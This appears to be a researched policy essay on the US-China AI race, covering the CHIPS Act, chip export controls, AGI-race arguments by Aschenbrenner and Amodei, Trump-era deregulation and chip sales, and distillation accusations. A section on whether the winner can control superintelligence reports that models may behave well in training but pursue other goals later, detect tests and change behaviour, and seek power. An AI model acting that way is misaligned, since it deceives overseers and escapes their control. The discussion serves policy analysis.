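Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act on August 9, 2022, which offered companies subsidies and tax credits to build chip factories in the United States. Companies that took the subsidies had to agree not to expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years. The act also gave the National Science Foundation a directorate for turning research into technology, similar to the separate National Technology Foundation the NSCAI had wanted.

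The commission had asked for much of this, but the idea was older. Fortune's *Why China Poses a Threat to the U.S. Semiconductor Market* (2017) reported that President Obama's science advisers urged the government in January 2017, before most Americans had heard of an AI race, to defend the American chip industry against a Chinese challenge. Senators John Cornyn and Mark Warner proposed the subsidies in 2020, and Congress authorized them in the defense bill of January 2021 but did not yet fund them. Then a chip shortage shut car factories. Schmidt and Work cited an estimate that the shortage had cost one American carmaker $2.5 billion.

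In the title of the fact sheet it published on the day of the signing, the White House said the act would "Lower Costs, Create Jobs, Strengthen Supply Chains, and Counter China" (cited in Steinfeld, 2025). Rivalry with China helped win votes from both parties, but AI was a minor theme. Worries about supply chains and factory jobs would probably have produced some version of the law even without talk of an AI race. The NSCAI did give the law's supporters another argument, that AI could not run without the chips.

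SCSP later reported that the United States had made progress in securing its own supply of chips, helped by $400 billion in private investment.

### The export controls of October 2022

For years, American officials had been content to keep China a generation or two behind in chips. On September 16, 2022, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said at a Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) conference that the United States had to keep "as large a lead as possible" in certain technologies. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* treats that statement as the starting point for the export controls that followed.

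The Commerce Department issued the export controls three weeks later, on October 7. Companies could no longer sell China the most powerful AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, or computers that contained them. They also could not sell Chinese factories the equipment for making advanced chips. Americans needed a license to help such factories, even to continue servicing their machines. Wilse-Samson explains in *High Technology Competition* that the department also applied its rules to some products that foreign companies made with American technology. This mattered because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan.

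The most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, had been off limits to China since 2019. The new rules covered many other kinds of equipment. But Nvidia designed versions of its chips for China that communicated slowly enough to fall just within the chip limits, and the department tightened the rules a year later.

Officials presented the controls as a matter of national security. According to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, their stated purpose was to limit China's ability to make chips for uses contrary to American security and foreign policy interests. Chhabra has since said that American technology should not help adversaries build AI to be "turned against American troops". In his speech, Sullivan said the controls on Russia after it invaded Ukraine showed that such measures could impose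 costs on adversaries and "even over time degrade their battlefield capabilities" (quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, 2025).

The United States had worried about Chinese military technology for decades, but in October 2022 it changed how it restricted exports. Allen (2023), a CSIS analyst, points out that for nearly thirty years American rules had depended on who the Chinese buyer was and what the goods were for. In 2015, for instance, the government stopped Intel from supplying certain Chinese supercomputing centers that it linked to nuclear weapons work, but other Chinese customers could still buy the same chips. After October 2022, even Chinese hospitals and games companies could not buy advanced AI chips such as Nvidia's H100.

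The controls also went well beyond what the NSCAI had recommended. Its *Blueprint for Action* (2021) called for controls on "discrete chokepoints", above all lithography machines, to be imposed jointly with the Netherlands and Japan. It warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips could do more harm than good to American competitiveness. For AI chips, it proposed only the certificates and sales reports, which the commissioners expected to cause little delay. The Biden administration banned the chips outright, and did so before the Dutch and Japanese governments had agreed to follow.

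The NSCAI helped prepare the controls on chipmaking equipment, but Sullivan and the officials who had come from CSET did more to bring about the ban on AI chips.

The old military concern can explain much of the ban, including its breadth, without the idea of a race. The commissioners had admitted that rules about end use would not stop "determined adversaries" from getting technology. An official who cared only about Chinese weapons could reasonably conclude that the only safe course was to sell the best chips to nobody in China.

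Concern about supply chains explains little of what Sullivan said, since the controls disrupted them. His stated aim was as large a lead as possible. A control meant to keep certain weapons out of China's hands succeeds when China lacks those weapons, but if the aim is the largest possible lead, no gap between the two countries is ever large enough. That is the logic of a race, and by 2022 it was official policy.

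The controls have had mixed results. SCSP thinks weak enforcement has limited their effect, and that Beijing is putting huge resources into replacing American technology. It also considers China's lack of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines the main obstacle to its further progress, which suggests that the narrow measures the NSCAI favored have mattered a great deal.

### Schmidt's two roles

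Critics of the commission thought too many of its members stood to profit from its advice. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organize protests at Google against a Pentagon project to analyze drone footage, called it "an extraordinarily conflicted quasi-government body writing policy and legislation from the sidelines". Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle had all sought Pentagon cloud contracts. One such contract, known as JEDI, was worth $10 billion. Meanwhile, their executives were helping to write recommendations that the Pentagon rent computing from "a pool of vetted cloud providers" and use more commercial AI.

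CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups while he chaired the commission, without disclosing this to the public (republished by Newsio, 2022). During that time, the commission was writing proposals that became law and sent billions of dollars to the industry. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any ethics rules.

The commission's defenders can say that Congress chose these people because they knew the industry. Members of both parties nominated them, and in 2018 it would have been hard to find people who understood large AI systems but had no tie to the companies building them. Martijn Rasser of CNAS told Simonite that the commission had produced "a very concrete, strategic plan" and that it was fantastic to see so much of it in legislation.

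In the *Preface* to NSCAI's final report, the commissioners cited five public meetings, more than 700 pages of drafts posted for comment and more than 2,500 pages released in response to records requests as evidence of their openness. Some of this openness was required by a federal judge, who ruled that the commission had to release records and open its meetings after the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued it. These disclosures would not have shown the public which start-ups Schmidt was investing in.

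The recommendations only partly favored the commissioners' companies. More Pentagon spending on AI and cloud services would clearly have helped those companies. But the commissioners also complained that a few large companies were coming to dominate AI, and proposed a national research infrastructure so that universities and smaller firms could compete. Google and Amazon had little reason to want stronger competitors, although at least Amazon could have profited by renting them servers.

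## How did it become a race to artificial general intelligence?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than two months after the United States banned sales of the best AI chips to China. Over the next two years, many American officials came to believe that the contest with China might be over AGI. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, says that a few years earlier hardly anyone, even in Silicon Valley, took AGI seriously as a security threat, and that policymakers dismissed the subject.

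The ideas were older than ChatGPT and came from a small community of philosophers, programmers and donors who feared that advanced AI could escape human control. One of them, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the first project to build a superintelligent machine might gain a decisive strategic advantage. According to Transformer, three such beliefs became popular in Washington after ChatGPT: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would dominate for good. Bostrom had meant his argument largely as a warning, but it also became a reason to hurry once people saw China as the likely rival.

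### Who paid for the ideas to spread

Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had helped start CSET, paid for much of the work that brought these ideas into government. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, funds the foundation, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. It also funded RAND and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during Joe Biden's presidency. Transformer reports that the foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million, and that the foundation's founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025.

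Jason Matheny founded CSET and ran RAND, both grantees of the foundation. Before that, he researched threats to human survival at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed.

Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, and it supports the Tarbell Center, where the journalist who wrote Transformer's article is in residence. Transformer discloses both ties. They give it a reason to go easy on the foundation, though the article criticizes the race story that some of the foundation's grantees helped spread.

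The grants help to explain how a fairly obscure set of ideas reached officials so quickly, but they aren't evidence that every recipient agreed with those ideas. In 2024 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a plan for democracies to get ahead in AI, which he credited to RAND. A year later RAND published an essay by the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that AGI would overturn nuclear deterrence. The foundation also wasn't the only funder in the field, since Eric Schmidt was backing SCSP.

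### *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He extended recent trends in computing power, spending and algorithms, and concluded that AI might be able to do any remote job by about 2027. He argued that such AI would then speed up AI research and lead to vastly superhuman systems about a year later, according to an online *Summary of Situational Awareness*.

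Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to argue that the winner of the race would dominate. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributed this one-sided result to a technological lead of 20 or 30 years. If superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, he reasoned, a lead of one to three years could be as decisive, and a few months might suffice if progress were fast enough.

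He thought this advantage would defeat even nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote about what would happen "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI". He did not claim that China was already racing, and admitted that he did not know the party's intentions. He expected it to take AGI seriously as AI companies' revenues soared, and thought China would then have two ways to catch up. It could outbuild the United States, since it had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States had in total, and he estimated that Huawei's chips were only two or three times worse than Nvidia's in performance per dollar. It could also steal the algorithms.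 He accused American laboratories of handing China the key secrets of AGI "on a silver platter", and wanted the government to help secure them.

He also argued that a big American lead would make AI safer, which gave people who feared AI a reason to support a race. A two-year lead would let the United States stop for six months at the most dangerous moment to check that its systems were under control, which it would not dare to do with a lead of only two months. He dismissed a safety treaty as "fanciful", because a country that cheated could gain a decisive edge within months. In his view, once it was clear that the United States would win, it could offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs, in return for rules on safety and the spread of superintelligence.

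*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this story helps create the danger it describes. If Americans announce that the loser will be at the winner's mercy, Chinese leaders have good reason to believe it too. Aschenbrenner could answer that they would reach that conclusion anyway as the technology improved. Soon after his essay came out, he started a hedge fund, which now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers. The fund suggests that he believes his forecast, but it also gives him a financial interest in convincing others.

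### Amodei's "entente"

Four months later Amodei, the head of Anthropic, offered a gentler plan in *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay is mostly about curing diseases and ending poverty. But he saw no strong reason to think AI would favor democracy or peace by itself, and he feared it would strengthen propaganda and surveillance. He therefore wanted democracies to have the upper hand when what he calls "powerful AI" arrived.

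Amodei called his plan the "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated, and eventually they would be better off accepting the offer too and giving up the competition. The result might be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies seemed to have no serious rival.

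Amodei's argument relied less than Aschenbrenner's on a sudden leap in AI. He wrote in a footnote that AI would probably help to build better AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people might imagine. He said only that democracies "may be able to" turn a temporary lead into a durable one. His plan is easier to believe because it depends more on alliances and supply chains than on a few decisive months. But it also gives China more time to respond, and Amodei did not explain why a nuclear-armed state would wait while its rivals sought "robust military superiority".

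### The goal enters official documents

In a National Security Memorandum on AI signed on October 24, 2024, Biden told agencies to keep the United States ahead in developing safe AI and to adopt the most capable models for national security work. He warned of losing ground to "strategic competitors" and made tracking foreign efforts to spy on the American AI industry a top intelligence priority. He also assigned the AI Safety Institute, a small Commerce Department office, to work with companies to test new models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. An accompanying framework barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from decisions about launching nuclear weapons.

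Biden's memorandum focused on general-purpose models from private laboratories, whereas the Pentagon's plans a decade earlier had been about machines for particular military tasks. Biden did not order anyone to build AGI, and he treated security and testing as part of staying ahead.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went much further in November. Its first recommendation on technology was a "Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) asked Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also recommended that the Pentagon give AI equipment a "DX" rating, its highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

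The commission defined AGI as AI "as good as or better than" humans at all kinds of thinking, but also said it would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. Matching people and surpassing the best of them are different goals, so it is unclear when the program would have succeeded.

Jacob Helberg, a member of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The commission offered no evidence for this. Its key findings described a Chinese effort to use AI for economic growth and for military purposes such as drones, data processing and decision-making. The commission judged that China was advancing rapidly but with "mixed success", and that the United States led in models and total computing power. The findings do not mention AGI, which appears in the nearly 800-page report only where the commission recommends that the United States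 pursue it.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, gave a different reason in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies to warn them. His advice was reasonable, and DeepSeek's success soon afterward showed that such surprises were possible. It was a good argument for better intelligence on Chinese laboratories, but not for a crash program, because it would apply equally whether or not China was racing.

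Axios asked Kuiken how the commission had weighed the danger of losing control of AGI. He talked instead about who should own it, saying he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week", and added that the risks would have to be confronted along the way.

He likened the proposal to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program because the government had contracted with industry for both. But the commission notes in its chapter that China built an atomic bomb in 1964 through its own national program, so even a successful Manhattan Project did not keep the weapon from America's rivals for long.

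By the end of Biden's term, staying ahead of China seemed to dominate his advisers' thinking about AI. In January 2025 two Axios reporters, quoted by Transformer, wrote that Biden's senior advisers always returned to China when they talked privately about AI, and that all their decisions were meant to stop it from "beating us to the AI punch". Their summary of these conversations with unnamed officials was probably too simple, since Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. But the summary fits what his officials had done about chips since 2022.

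### Would a small lead bring lasting dominance?

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the belief that the first to build superintelligence will rule the rest the "dominance doctrine". The case for racing on these grounds needs five premises:

1. AI that can do AI research will arrive within a few years.
2. It will speed up research so much that a small lead becomes a huge one.
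3. The leader can turn that lead into weapons that no rival can withstand.
4. Rivals cannot copy, steal or sabotage their way out of defeat.
5. The leader can control what it builds.

Experts disagree about when AGI will arrive, but they have come to expect it sooner. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that many now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it is already here. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero". He thinks that computers cannot make real commitments to the world, and that AI companies and defense contractors profit from both hopes and fears about AGI. He is right about the incentives, but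 his near-certainty is hard to defend because AI already does much of the engineering for new AI.

The second premise rests on a feedback loop. The number and ability of human researchers now limit AI progress. If AI did the research, each improvement would help produce the next. Amadori and colleagues explain that any gap in capability would then keep growing. Even shortages of chips or energy might ease if AI designed more efficient hardware.

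However, the leader's advantage in capability can grow while its lead in time stays the same. Suppose that AI's capability doubles every three months and the follower is six months behind. The leader will always be four times as capable, and the absolute difference between them will keep growing, but the follower will still reach each level six months after the leader. If progress accelerates, the leader may be a hundred times as capable, but with equal resources the delay is still six months. To make its lead permanent, the leader must either hold the follower back, for example by denying it chips, or use its advantage before the six months are up.

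The Gulf War is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the coalition had spent many years building its equipment and training people to use it. A laboratory with excellent drone designs would still need factories, and Rendall and colleagues note the objection that even the best ideas must go through procurement and production. The best reply is that software doesn't need a factory. Situational Awareness includes a scenario in which the first superintelligent systems shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking alone.

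Nuclear weapons are the hardest case. Fearon argues that states could protect them with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues reply that people speculating about what superintelligence could do are like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. That is a fair warning against confidence, but it applies to Aschenbrenner's predictions as much as to Fearon's. Besides, even the fear that its missiles are vulnerable could make a government quicker to fire them in a crisis.

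Overwhelming force also does not guarantee that other countries will obey. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* points out that even with wonder weapons, a country would face limits in turning military power into political results. In 1948, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union still blockaded West Berlin. A believer in decisive strategic advantage can answer that the United States had few bombs then and could not have disarmed the Soviet Union without heavy losses, as superintelligence might. But the winner would still have to stop other countries' AI programs, and few Americans who talk of winning have said they would do that.

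### Copying, theft and sabotage

The side that is behind may be able to catch up quickly, as DeepSeek did with its rival to o1. Situational Awareness contains some of the best evidence that a lead could be lost through leaks or theft. Aschenbrenner thought that the main secrets of a new method could be passed on in an hour's call, and that a rival could steal a finished model. A rival that then took fewer precautions than the Americans might even overtake them.

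His answer was much tighter security. That could work for a while, and a thief would still need enough chips to run a stolen model. If AI began improving very quickly, a model stolen a few months earlier might also be badly out of date. But these are reasons to guard laboratories and chips, which would be worth doing even without a rush to build AGI.

Sabotage is a bigger problem for a rush to AGI. In March 2025 Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of Scale AI, opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. This was a change of emphasis for Schmidt and Wang. Schmidt had spent years urging the country to compete harder, and only weeks earlier Wang had paid for a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

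Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believed superintelligence would be powerful. In a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, they compared a country that alone possessed it to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. For that reason, they argued, no country could expect to get it unopposed. A state that saw a rival close to superintelligence would fear domination if the rival succeeded and catastrophe if the rival lost control, so it would have a reason to stop the project, first by hacking it and perhaps eventually by bombing data centers. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They still wanted the United States to compete, by using AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces and by keeping dangerous systems away from terrorists.

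Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt that states would do this. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. It is hard to imagine either government bombing a nuclear power's data centers over what looks like harmless research. AI is also much harder to count than missiles, so a government might not know when to act. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and it might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

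A crash program will probably fail if sabotage works, and a failed attempt at sabotage may lead to war. Aschenbrenner saw this danger too, expecting "tremendous" incentives for a first strike and comparing Taiwan, with its chip factories, to a Berlin of 1960 that held most of the world's uranium. He still thought racing was safer than letting China win, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought that trying to win outright would provoke an attack.

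### Can the winner control it?

The dominance doctrine assumes that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to control it. Aschenbrenner himself called reliable control of AI much smarter than people "an unsolved technical problem", though he thought it was solvable. Developers train AI by rewarding behavior they like, but this doesn't show them why a system behaves that way, so it might act well in training and pursue something else later. Rendall and colleagues add that leading models can now often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behavior accordingly. Power helps with almost any goal, so a badly trained superintelligence might seek it even if it had no ill will toward people.

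It is uncertain how likely this is. In the 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043, though not necessarily a superintelligent one. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, thinks that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he argues that if power-seeking AI emerged in the leading American laboratory, the United States would have gained nothing by beating China. He therefore calls Amodei's plan "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests".

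The best answer to Tegmark is still Aschenbrenner's argument that if somebody is going to build superintelligence, it should be somebody with enough of a lead to be careful. This depends on whether the leader is willing to give up some of that lead when the time comes. American companies also race against one another, and one that stops for six months may lose its place to another. Amodei has since called for a slower pace himself.

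Aschenbrenner hoped for an American lead of about two years and wrote that a lead of two months would leave "no margin at all for safety". Today's lead of some months is closer to the two months he feared, although the American advantage in computing power is much larger.

Aschenbrenner's argument also assumes that China will eventually make an all-out attempt of its own. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet seem determined to do so. If they are right, the United States may already have some of the time for caution that Aschenbrenner hoped to gain by racing, and it could lose that time by provoking China into a race.

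## What changed after DeepSeek and Trump's return?

On January 20, 2025, Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, its rival to OpenAI's o1. Trump's officials kept the idea of a race with China but, unlike Biden's, saw it as a reason to have fewer rules for AI companies at home and sell more American technology abroad. By late 2026, though, they were tightening the rules on chips again.

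### DeepSeek R1 and the Sputnik comparison

R1 roughly matched o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek let anyone download the model for free and explained how it was trained. Researchers gave a model problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for getting them right. An early version learned to reason at greater length and correct its own mistakes without training on worked examples. The researchers then added some examples to the training to make the released model's reasoning easier to follow.

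A reported training cost of $5.6 million startled Americans most. That figure was for V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, and it covered only the final training run, which took about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, priced at $2 an hour. DeepSeek noted that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people still compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on chips and staff. Dario Amodei said that one of Anthropic's 2024 models had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and argued that V3 was about as cheap as the usual fall in costs would predict. As a competitor, he had a reason to play DeepSeek down, but he was comparing the cost of training one model with the cost of training another.

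On January 27 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Americans had been making the Sputnik comparison since 2017, and it suited R1 better than it had suited a government plan, because this time a rival had surprised them with a working product. But unlike Sputnik, which put the Soviet Union ahead, R1 only matched a four-month-old American model. DeepSeek had also trained it on an American chip, the H800, which Nvidia had designed to fall just within the export controls of 2022.

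David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, used R1 as an argument for deregulation. In a statement quoted by Transformer, he said it showed that Trump was right to revoke Biden's order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Trump revoked the order on the day R1 came out, and the Republican platform had promised the repeal six months earlier, so R1 cannot have prompted the decision. The order also had not held companies back much. It mainly required developers to tell the government about very large training runs and share the results of safety tests, and OpenAI released o1 while it was in force. China was already requiring companies to register chatbots with a regulator before offering them to the public. Sacks could still argue that Biden's order was a first step toward heavier rules.

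R1 was at least as useful to supporters of export controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Amodei cited R1 when he called for stricter controls.

### Vance's speech and the AI Action Plan

Three days after taking office, Trump gave his staff 180 days to write a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Vice President JD Vance promoted the same goal on February 11 at a summit in Paris, part of a series that Britain had started in 2023 to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," Vance said. He promised that the most powerful AI would come from the United States and run on American chips, and he urged Europeans to loosen their rules. He also warned governments against cheap technology from authoritarian states, an apparent reference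 to China. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed.

Vance's speech changed no law, but he used it to signal to allies that American policy had changed. He treated concern about safety as a way to fall behind, whereas Biden had treated security and testing as part of staying ahead less than four months earlier.

The administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. "America is the country that started the AI race," Trump said at the launch, which Axios covered, and he declared that America would win it. The plan was a list of more than 90 instructions and recommendations to federal agencies:

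- **Regulation.** Agencies should remove federal rules that slow AI, and consider a state's AI laws before giving it AI-related money.
- **Infrastructure.** The government should speed up permits for data centers, chip factories and power supplies, and offer federal land.
- **Government use.** Agencies should buy and use more AI, especially the Pentagon.
- **Exports.** The United States should sell allies complete packages of chips, models and software.
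- **Controls.** The Commerce Department should enforce chip controls better, explore ways to check where chips are, and restrict parts for chipmaking machines.
- **Safety.** The government should pay for research on understanding and controlling AI, and test frontier models for dangers such as help with biological weapons.

Trump signed three executive orders the same day to carry out parts of the plan. One sped up permits for data centers and another set up the export program. The third told agencies not to buy models that the administration considered ideologically biased.

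The plan's safety measures went further than Vance's speech had suggested. But the plan opened with a sentence about "global dominance", and few people abroad would have noticed the safety measures after that. It came out as AI specialists were gathering for a conference in Shanghai. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant complained that the sentence made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

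### The attempt to override state laws

Congress had passed few laws on AI, so most AI laws came from the states. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of these laws for ten years. Supporters such as Senator Ted Cruz argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies and help China. AI companies also lobbied for federal law to override state AI laws. But some Republicans wanted to keep state laws that protected children and musicians, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from the bill.

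Trump tried again in November to override state AI laws, writing on social media that without a single federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race". Republican leaders failed to get preemption into that year's defense bill, so Trump signed an executive order on December 11. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some federal money for broadband. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the order relied on the threat of lawsuits and lost funds.

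In the order, Trump wrote that the United States was in a race with adversaries and that its companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. The only state law he singled out was Colorado's, which is meant to stop AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. It puts few limits on how companies train frontier models, so repealing it would hardly change America's position against China. A better argument for preemption, which doesn't depend on China, is that one set of rules is cheaper to follow than fifty.

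### From AGI to market share

Fear of losing a race to AGI had helped justify Biden's limits on chip sales. Several of Trump's officials did not share that fear. Sriram Krishnan, for example, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", in a statement quoted by Transformer. This view affected policy, because there is much less reason to deny China chips if nobody is about to gain a decisive lead by building AGI. AI has since advanced fast enough to make Krishnan's verdict look premature.

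Sacks instead said that winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack" (the chips, cloud services, models and applications that make up an AI system). He reasoned that countries that want AI will build data centers anyway, and that if American companies cannot sell them chips, Huawei eventually will. Switching is expensive once programmers have written their software for one company's chips, so early sales lead to later ones. The revenue also pays for research on the next generation of chips.

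The administration first applied this thinking in the Persian Gulf. In May 2025 Trump announced deals to supply large numbers of American chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Critics feared that some would end up in China. Sacks replied that AI servers are two-ton racks about eight feet tall, so an inspector could go to a data center and count them.

Sacks also applied the argument to China, saying it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, agreed. According to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026), he has said that blocking Nvidia would surrender the world's largest semiconductor market to Chinese products that can now do much of what Nvidia's do.

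The weakness of the case for selling chips to China is that Chinese laboratories can use them as soon as they arrive, while the hoped-for damage to Huawei would take years and may never come if Beijing supports the company regardless. Sales also carry a military risk. Talking Points Memo cites a New York Times report that China's armed forces have openly sought Nvidia's chips since 2019, though Huang considers such worries overblown. While chips are scarce, any that go to China are also unavailable to American companies.

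Sacks had a better case for selling chips to other countries. A data center in Abu Dhabi that serves local customers adds to America's market share without giving China any computing power. But counting the racks in a data center doesn't show who is using them over the internet, and tracking that remote use became the main problem for chip policy in 2026.

### Chip policy loosens

A week before leaving office, Biden's Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a law firm's summary, describes its aim as a "trusted technology ecosystem" that would keep advanced AI from foreign adversaries. The rule divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, most other countries could each buy up to about 50,000 over several years, and China and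 other adversaries could not buy any. The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Companies and foreign governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement but took a long time to produce one.

The administration reversed its policy on chip sales to China within months. In April it stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. In July it relented, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained that the United States wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

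Trump's decision to allow sales of the much stronger H200 became a formal rule on January 15, 2026. Until then, the default was to refuse a license. Officials would now consider each application on its merits, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, provided the seller could show there were enough chips for American customers. An independent laboratory had to check every shipment. The Federal Register text also required applicants to list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* adds two commercial conditions, a 25 percent tariff and a cap on sales to China at 50 percent of the American volume.

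These conditions were a compromise between two ideas of the race, letting Nvidia compete for Chinese customers while keeping more of each chip's total output in the United States. The compromise has had little chance to work. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it still made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. Sacks's plan to keep China dependent needed Beijing's cooperation, which Beijing has mostly withheld.

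### The distillation accusation

Chinese companies can also make up for a shortage of chips by learning from American models. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Distillation is common and legitimate, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Within days of R1's success, Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

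Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a much broader accusation in September 2026. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, hid the source of their requests by sending them through middlemen known as "transfer stations", and used software that switched to another route when an American company blocked one.

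The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure "misleading", because it left out the true cost of the data taken from American models.

The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out after that period. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind, but DeepSeek could not have used either American model to train the R1 that alarmed investors in January 2025. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users, which made it hard to copy. DeepSeek has said that it did not deliberately train R1 on OpenAI's outputs, though some were in the web pages it used.

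Other evidence suggests that distillation is widespread. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters found that Chinese organizations were using increasingly sophisticated methods to train models on the output of American models, partly to offset the limits on chips. It is less clear how much distillation has contributed to the progress of Chinese models.

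The NSA, CISA and FBI tied the accusation to the race by calling distillation a threat to "U.S. technological leadership". Sacks had cited R1 in 2025 as proof that China was a strong competitor and that American companies needed more freedom, but in 2026 the agencies cited it as a product of copying and wanted those companies to guard their models better. They recommended watching for suspicious accounts, sharing intelligence and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less useful.

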